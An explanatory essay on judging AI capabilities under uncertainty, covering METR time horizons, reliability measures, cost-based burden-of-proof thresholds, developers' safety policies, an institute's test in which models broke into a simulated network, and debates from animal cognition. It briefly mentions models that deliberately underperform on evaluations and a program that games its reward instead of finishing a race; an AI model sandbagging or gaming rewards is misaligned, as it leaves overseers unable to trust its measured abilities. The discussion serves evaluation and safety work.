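Here *p* is the chance that the system completes a task of length *t*, and *β* measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon isn't how long the AI works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

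The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was usually four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. When METR first tested GPT-5 in 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong). A curve through those two points would put the 95% horizon at about four minutes and the 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. So whether we say the model can do tasks that take two hours or only tasks that take half a minute depends on how reliable it has to be.

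The last two figures are extrapolations that METR doesn't report. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If scoring mistakes make 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect system can't reach 99%.

A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The FrontierMath results showed the same pattern. If a user gives GPT-5 one of these tasks ten times, there is at least a one in three chance that all ten attempts succeed. If every attempt were a coin toss, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

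METR has since enlarged its collection to 228 tasks. These are the revised 50% horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), together with the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
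| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% without any change to the model, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the collection contains few tasks that the model can't do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". So there is no precise current figure for the best models.

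The human times are uncertain too. Of the 31 tasks in the larger collection that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' growth rate hardly changed in any version of this analysis, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a particular model can do.

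Equal ratios between horizons may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. For the same reason, a threshold slightly stricter than 80% could have reduced GPT-5's horizon from 25 minutes to a few minutes.

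Horizons for other kinds of work can be much shorter. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives figures on the company's own use of AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success and found that those extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

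Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. But part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues gave METR's own software problems to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. If OpenAI timed its tasks by its own researchers, a task that took them two hours could take a newcomer more than a day. METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project, so the horizons overstate what an AI system can take over from an experienced employee.

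### When one success is enough

If someone can check the output cheaply and conclusively, a low success rate matters only because failed attempts cost money. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test on 68 open Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra resolved two with proofs that Lean accepted. Its success rate was only 3%, but the 66 failures don't make either proof less valid. At $300 per problem, testing this model cost at most $20,400, or about $10,200 per solution.

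Some results are easy to check even without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that if a map given by polynomial formulas changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another such map can reverse it. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, which he said Claude Fable 5 had discovered. A mathematician can check a counterexample like this by confirming that the factor is the same everywhere and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, which makes it impossible to reverse. A computer can do both calculations, and the answer doesn't depend on how many failed attempts came first.

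But a few announced results are poor evidence of how a model will do on the next problem. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint in a lecture that "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call the announced solutions a numerator without a denominator. A mathematician can build on the counterexample without knowing how many attempts were made, but needs that number to decide whether to spend $300 on another conjecture.

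Repeated attempts become much less useful if the checker makes mistakes. If a model is right 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, then out of 10,000 answers the checker would accept 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones. An accepted answer would have about a 17% chance of being correct. The proof checker Lean makes such errors extremely unlikely, provided the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

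When people have to check the answers, their time can cost more than the attempts. First Proof brought together thirty experts for two days to grade five systems' answers to ten problems. GPT-6 Astra's seven correct solutions cost $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a harness built on the same model, got two more right for $1,888, and neither figure includes the experts' time. First Proof also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so that a wrong answer scored lower than no answer. This is sensible where checking is expensive, because a system that leaves a problem blank instead of answering it wrongly saves its users the work of finding the mistake.

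One success can also be enough for harmful uses. A hacker usually finds out immediately whether an attack has worked and can try again if it hasn't. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95% of the time. Pass@k is the right measure here, provided that *k* reflects how many attempts an attacker has the resources to make without being caught.

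### When nearly every attempt must succeed

By contrast, when an AI agent pays a company's bills overnight, nobody checks a payment before the money leaves the account. If the agent pays each bill correctly 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of paying 100 bills without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. The company should therefore look at pass^k, with *k* set to the number of bills the agent will pay before anyone reviews its work.

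By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 correct payments in a row. The bills in the test should be as varied as the company's real ones, because paying the same bill correctly 3,000 times shows almost nothing about an invoice in a foreign currency.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, which can help. If the agent fails only on foreign invoices, the company can send those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. An agent that makes the same number of errors at random is harder to use safely, since any payment could be wrong. Two systems with the same average success rate can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

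### Whether people face the same rule

People also get credit for one success when that is all that matters. A high jumper has up to three attempts at each height, and clearing the bar on the third counts. Mathematicians are famous for their best theorems, and hardly anyone asks how many problems they failed to solve. We ask for more than one success when others can't easily check or undo the work. Airlines retest their pilots regularly, and hospitals would not employ a surgeon based on one good operation.

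Critics often apply a standard to AI that they don't apply to people. In METR's original study, human professionals succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%. Some of them may have given up early, so this rate doesn't measure ability alone. But anyone who says that an AI system can't do such tasks because it fails half the time should be prepared to say the same of these professionals.

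There are better reasons to require more successes from AI systems. A learner driver can fail the test four times, pass on the fifth attempt and then drive for decades. One pass is informative because examiners know a lot about people, including that someone who can drive safely in one town can usually do so in the next. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which abilities go together in a new AI system. More evidence is also easier to collect for AI systems, since a developer can run the same model thousands of times, while few people would agree to take a driving test that often.

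People also learn from their attempts. The driver who passes on the fifth attempt has probably improved since the first and will probably keep the skill. When GPT-5 solved a problem for the first time on its thirty-second run, it kept nothing from that run, so its chance of solving the problem on a thirty-third run would have been the same as on the first.

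## Who bears the burden of proof

Evidence about a capability usually leaves some doubt, but people have to act anyway. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its new model could help someone build a weapon, and a hospital thinks there is a 40% chance that another model can read X-rays as well as a radiologist. The developer would be wise to act as if its model has the ability, and the hospital would be wise to act as if the other model doesn't. They are equally unsure, but the developer would do more harm by overlooking a real ability, while the hospital would do more harm by relying on one the model lacks.

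### A threshold set by costs

Let *p* be the probability that a capability is present, *F* the cost of a false positive and *M* the cost of a false negative, or miss. If we act as if the capability is present, we go wrong only when it is absent, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If we act as if it is absent, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting as if it is present is therefore cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

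*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose that a false alarm would cost the developer and its users $10 million in extra safeguards and delays, while a missed weapons capability would cost $190 million. The threshold for adding safeguards is then a 5% probability that the model has the capability, since 10 / (10 + 190) = 0.05. At a probability of 40%, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected cost of $76 million, compared with $6 million for adding them.

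For the hospital, wrongly trusting the model might instead be the worse mistake, because patients' tumours would go unnoticed. If it wrongly rejects the model, it keeps paying radiologists for work the model could do. If the first mistake is 19 times as bad as the second, the threshold is 95%.

The threshold determines who bears the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to release the first model without safeguards must show with evidence that the probability it has the capability is below 5%, while selling the second model to the hospital requires evidence that puts the probability above 95%. If a test is inconclusive, both decisions stay as they were.

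A low threshold also requires a good test. In an earlier example, failure on a fair test lowered the probability of an ability from 50% to 5%, which just meets the developer's threshold. Failure on a test with an unfamiliar answer format lowered the probability only to 39%, far above the threshold.

The more a precaution costs, the more probable a capability must be to justify it. Suppose a missed capability would cause $100 million in damage, and either of two precautions would prevent all of it. If keeping records of suspicious use costs $1 million, it is worth doing when the probability that the model has the capability is above 1%. If withholding the model costs $50 million, it is worth doing only when that probability is above 50%. A developer who puts the probability at 10% can consistently keep records and still release the model.

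The rule's weakness is that its inputs are often guesses. Nobody knows how much harm a biological attack with an AI system's help would do. If estimates of *M* range from 10 to 1,000 times *F*, the threshold could be anywhere from 9% to 0.1%. With a large enough *M*, no model could pass any test, and the rule would forbid anything that someone can imagine ending in disaster. It helps to count *F* in full, including the medical research that a precaution would slow down, and to limit *M* to the harm that the model would add to what people could already do without it. The result will still be rough, but two people who disagree about releasing a model can at least find out whether they disagree about what it can do or about how harmful a mistake would be.

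### Ruling a dangerous capability out

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a voluntary safety policy called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025, the policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached certain capability thresholds. Anthropic explained that May that the policy also required them for any model the company had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold, so a model whose capabilities were uncertain was treated as if it had reached the threshold.

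Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, though it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A model would reach that threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the stronger safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks, which are used because nobody can safely test whether a model helps people build a weapon. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

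The consequences of the two possible errors favoured that decision. The safeguards included programs that monitor questions and answers and block a narrow class of them, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop anyone from stealing the network. These used some extra computing power and would occasionally block a legitimate question. Anthropic could remove them if later tests were reassuring, but nobody could undo an attack. Another reason for the decision was that Anthropic wanted practice with the safeguards before it was certain to need them.

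To rule out a capability, a developer has to say beforehand what result would do so. Otherwise it can explain away any score after seeing it. In their reporting standard, described earlier, McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that none of the three reports it examined, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave concrete conditions of this kind.

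Human experts' scores are a natural threshold for ruling out a capability, since a model that does worse than experts on such questions is less likely to be a useful substitute for one. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though on one test the experts had answered a harder version of the questions. The tests therefore gave no grounds for ruling the capability out, but readers couldn't have learned this from Google's report.

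The format of a test can also hide a change that matters for safety. On multiple-choice questions about problems in virology experiments, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no more capable. The test's creators later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

Placing the burden on developers creates a conflict of interest, because the company that runs the tests also profits from a reassuring result. McCaslin and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars. Outside review reduces the problem. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the analysis of AI research automation in Anthropic's February risk report and didn't think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought that one piece of evidence, a survey about the use of Anthropic's models,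 was of little use for judging the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't met its burden of proof, but did not show that the risk was high.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) places a similar burden on the developers of the most advanced models. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to evaluate their models rigorously, to match the elicitation effort of a realistic attacker, and to guard against models that deliberately underperform. They must leave a safety margin when deciding how much risk is acceptable, in case their tests have missed something, and they must normally bring in independent evaluators. They must also tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their case for accepting the risk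 would no longer hold. Similar conditions were missing from the three reports in 2025.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's policy has another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution to research explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

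On 5 November 2026, after more than eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR published its findings, the main ones of which are summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

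Five days later, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

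A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores show an acceleration in research only after it has happened. A company that waits for observed results therefore accepts a false negative until they arrive. Anthropic had experienced this delay. In an earlier version of the filing, it added that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

Even the observed evidence was hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at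 both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models hadn't yet crossed the threshold. In November, Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't taken part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is not far from even. If missing a real doubling would be just twice as bad as a false alarm, the company should act at any probability above 33%. Whether the best estimate is slightly above or below 2 therefore hardly matters for the decision about safeguards.

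Outsiders can't check the forecast behind Anthropic's statement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to Zinner, the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

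An unpublished forecast isn't strong evidence, but it is tolerable for a safety warning, because a company that raises a false alarm about its own models suffers much of the harm itself. The statement appeared in a document for investors, however, and some of them may have taken a doubling in the pace of progress as good news. An investor deciding whether to pay more for the shares should ask for stronger evidence than someone deciding whether to take precautions.

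### A capability shown directly

Forecasts and proxies matter less when a model performs the dangerous task itself. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on attempts by three OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network. The network was the hardest the institute had built, with strong security controls and no planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

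Twelve successes out of twelve support a success rate above about 78% on this network. That is enough evidence for almost any threshold, whichever error is worse, so the remaining disagreement is about how widely the result applies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limits. The simulation had no security team watching for intruders, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the product to break into a real company. It also comes from a single network.

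Switching off the safeguards was the right way to find out what the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a way around them. After a result like this, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability. If the developer wants to offer the model to the public, it now bears the burden of showing that the safeguards work.

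### Morgan's canon and its critics

Psychologists who study animals have argued about the burden of proof for more than a century. In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should never credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain what it did. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony discover the trick by accident and gradually get better at it. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

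Morgan's canon is a preference for explanations that involve lower faculties, though people often describe it as a preference for simpler explanations. A lower explanation isn't always simpler. If a dog could open ten kinds of latch at the first attempt, ten lucky accidents would be a more complicated explanation than some grasp of how latches work. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't apply if we have independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

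Many sceptics apply something like the canon to language models, assuming that a correct answer came from memory or a shortcut until someone proves otherwise. As a rule for action, this sets a high threshold for evidence regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. That would suit the hospital with the X-ray model, but it would suit an aquarium keeper much less well, because his octopus may escape if he wrongly assumes it can't lift the lid of its tank.

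The philosopher Elliott Sober has criticised the canon as a rule for belief. He sees no general reason to prefer wrongly denying an animal a humanlike mind to wrongly crediting it with one. If two explanations fit what we have seen equally well, we should look for an observation that would distinguish them. Millière and Rathkopf quote his conclusion that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism." His view fits well with the cost-based rule, since the consequences of a mistake should affect what we do about an uncertain ability, but only evidence should determine how likely we think it is.

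The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the term "anthropodenial" for the opposite mistake of rejecting humanlike traits in animals before looking at the evidence. Chimpanzees sometimes kiss and embrace after a fight. De Waal thought it reasonable to call this reconciliation, because humans and chimpanzees are close relatives. When related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the same mental processes are probably responsible, since otherwise evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour in two different ways.

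De Waal's argument doesn't apply to AI, because language models and people have no common ancestor. Models learn from human writing, which is another reason for them to resemble us. But this also makes the resemblance harder to interpret, because a system trained on millions of human explanations could reproduce the wording of an explanation whether or not it has the underlying ability.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes a further bias he calls "anthropofabulation", which is judging animals or machines by human standards while overestimating how well humans meet them. In some experiments comparing children with chimpanzees, the children sat on the lap of someone they knew, while the chimpanzees faced a stranger behind a plastic screen. Researchers who assumed that children didn't depend on such support didn't notice that the comparison was unfair.

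Buckner finds the same bias in four common criticisms of neural networks. Critics say that networks need far too many examples. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained on more than 100 million games against itself, whereas Lee can't have played more than 50,000. Critics also say that tiny changes can fool networks. One network recognised a picture of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that no person would notice. The other two criticisms are that nobody can see how networks reach their decisions and that they exploit flaws in the scoring. In one boat-racing game, a program kept circling to collect bonuses and never finished the race.

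Buckner replies that people have versions of these faults too. They learn from more examples than we tend to assume, they often can't explain their own decisions, and they are notorious for gaming the rewards they are offered. He also argues that a network's classification of a doctored image may sometimes be correct. These replies are good reasons not to treat any of the four faults as proof that a system lacks intelligence, but they don't show that people and networks have the faults to the same degree. That has to be measured for each ability, and Buckner doesn't claim to have shown that the two kinds of mind are alike.

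Buckner is more persuasive about words such as "real" and "genuine". Some critics have denied that neural networks do any "real" learning, because they define learning as requiring the ability to demonstrate what was learned by reference to formal definitions. Buckner observes that, under that definition, children don't really learn to walk or talk. A critic who relies on such words can always demand a harder test after a system passes one.

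Raising the standard is sometimes fair, though. In 1997, the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but its programmers would have had to rewrite it completely to play any other game. People who had regarded chess as a test of general intelligence were right to change their minds, because they could now explain how a machine could pass the test without general intelligence. A critic who insists that a success wasn't "genuine" but can't offer such an explanation has no reason for raising the standard.

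### Reasons to ask more of AI

The most convincing reason for requiring more evidence from AI is that most tests of mental ability were designed for people. Like the driving test in the previous section, they rely on our knowledge of which human abilities go together. A bar exam, for example, doesn't check whether candidates can remember what a client said an hour ago, because nearly everyone who passes can. Millière and Rathkopf defend language models against unfair judgments, but they acknowledge that tests from psychology rest on many assumptions about how humans work, and that we have no reason to presume these hold for a model.

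Hype is another reason to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an AI system has a capability. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou et al., 2024) describes a "perfect storm" of commercial pressure and technology that is hard to understand. It adds that people readily see human qualities in objects and look for evidence of what they already believe. In one study it cites, participants did better at a task when they wrongly believed that an AI was helping them, and negative descriptions of the AI didn't remove this effect.

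In 2023, two researchers reported that they could read the coordinates of places around the world from a language model's internal states, and the report went viral as evidence that the model had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer and colleagues then fed a small untrained network data that included noisy versions of the coordinates, used a similar method on its internal states, and also recovered a rough world map. Since an untrained network can't have learned anything, a map of this kind isn't enough to show that a model understands geography.

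The philosopher Deborah Mayo would say that the claim about geography hadn't passed a severe test. In her account, a result is good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have given a different result had the claim been false. This test could produce a map even from an untrained network, which had no understanding to detect. A severe test would have to include a control of this kind from the start.

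But all tests should be severe, and hype is a reason to distrust a company's announcements rather than its systems. Once independent researchers have tested a system well, the company's hype no longer matters. A developer that wants to release a model also has a motive to play down its dangerous capabilities, so commercial pressure is a reason to discount a company's reassurances as well as its boasts.

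### Fair play for machines

Alan Turing made the classic case for the opposing view in a 1947 lecture in London, where he asked for "fair play" for machines. He observed that when a mathematician makes blunders while trying out a new technique, people overlook them and give him another chance, but they would probably show a machine no mercy. He thought that if we expect a machine to be infallible, we can't also expect it to be intelligent. He added that mathematicians have had years of training, so a machine should also have contact with people and a chance to learn their standards.

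The complaint about mercy still applies to language models, even though they are now trained on a great deal of human writing. Millière and Rathkopf find that researchers look for excuses when a person fails a test and for tricks when a model passes one. They also respond to the objection that humans are the only proper yardstick, since we are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what we write. They accept that human abilities are a sensible place to begin, but would use them as a guide to what to look for rather than as conditions that any thinking system must meet. Researchers would then use experiments, rather than a definition, to determine whether a model has an ability.

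Both sides of this dispute can cite the mismatch between human tests and AI systems. If a test designed for people is a poor guide to what a model can do, passing it is weaker evidence that the model has the ability, and failing it is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. A sceptic who dismisses a model's bar exam result because the exam was meant for humans can't then cite its failure on a children's puzzle as proof that it understands nothing. The mismatch means we need more evidence before reaching either conclusion.

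### Different evidence, same standard

To tell whether someone is applying a double standard, we have to separate how sure they want to be from how much new evidence they need to get there. Suppose an employer wants to be 95% sure that a translator is competent before hiring one. The employer uses a test that competent translators pass 90% of the time and incompetent ones pass 10% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of competence by nine. This table shows how confident the employer should be after one pass and after two, assuming that the second test is independent of the first:

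| Candidate | Before testing | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a translation degree | 80% | 97% | 99.7% |
| An AI system from a developer with a good record | 50% | 90% | 98.8% |
| An AI system known only from its advertising | 20% | 69% | 95.3% |

The employer applies the same 95% standard to everyone, but can hire the person after one test and must give both AI systems a second. This is because the person has a degree, and the employer knows what people with such degrees can usually do. The employer should also give two tests to a person with no qualifications and an implausible advertisement.

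The same pass may also be weaker evidence when it comes from an AI system. If the system could have memorised the test passages, an incompetent system might pass half the time, and a pass would raise the probability that the system is competent from 50% to only 64%. The employer can fix this by using an unpublished text. It would then be unfair to keep discounting the system's results because of memorisation.

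A double standard means requiring different probabilities when the evidence and the possible harms are the same. An employer who hires people at 95% but refuses the first AI system at 98.8% has to point to a difference in the possible harms. For example, clients might be able to sue a human translator but not a machine, or a confidential text might leak. If the employer can't name a difference, they are objecting to the kind of candidate rather than to its ability. People can prefer human translators for other reasons, such as keeping them employed, but those reasons aren't evidence about what a machine can do.

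AI systems don't need a higher threshold just because a mistake about one model affects everyone who uses it. If a thousand hospitals adopt an X-ray model that doesn't work, the harm is about a thousand times as great as in one hospital. But if the model does work and they all reject it, the lost benefit is also a thousand times as great. Both losses grow by the same factor, so the threshold, *F* / (*F* + *M*), stays the same. It rises only if harm grows faster than benefit, for example because every hospital would overlook the same kind of tumour and no second opinion would catch it. A larger scale does make it worth spending more on tests, since the cost of a test doesn't grow with the number of hospitals.

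Companies can apply a double standard to their own products. A company might advertise a model's skill at solving problems in virology experiments based on a few benchmark scores, then tell regulators that the same scores are too weak to show that the model could help anyone do dangerous laboratory work. If missing the danger would do more harm than a false alarm, and misleading customers would do more harm than underselling the product, the company should need less evidence to warn regulators than to advertise, not more.
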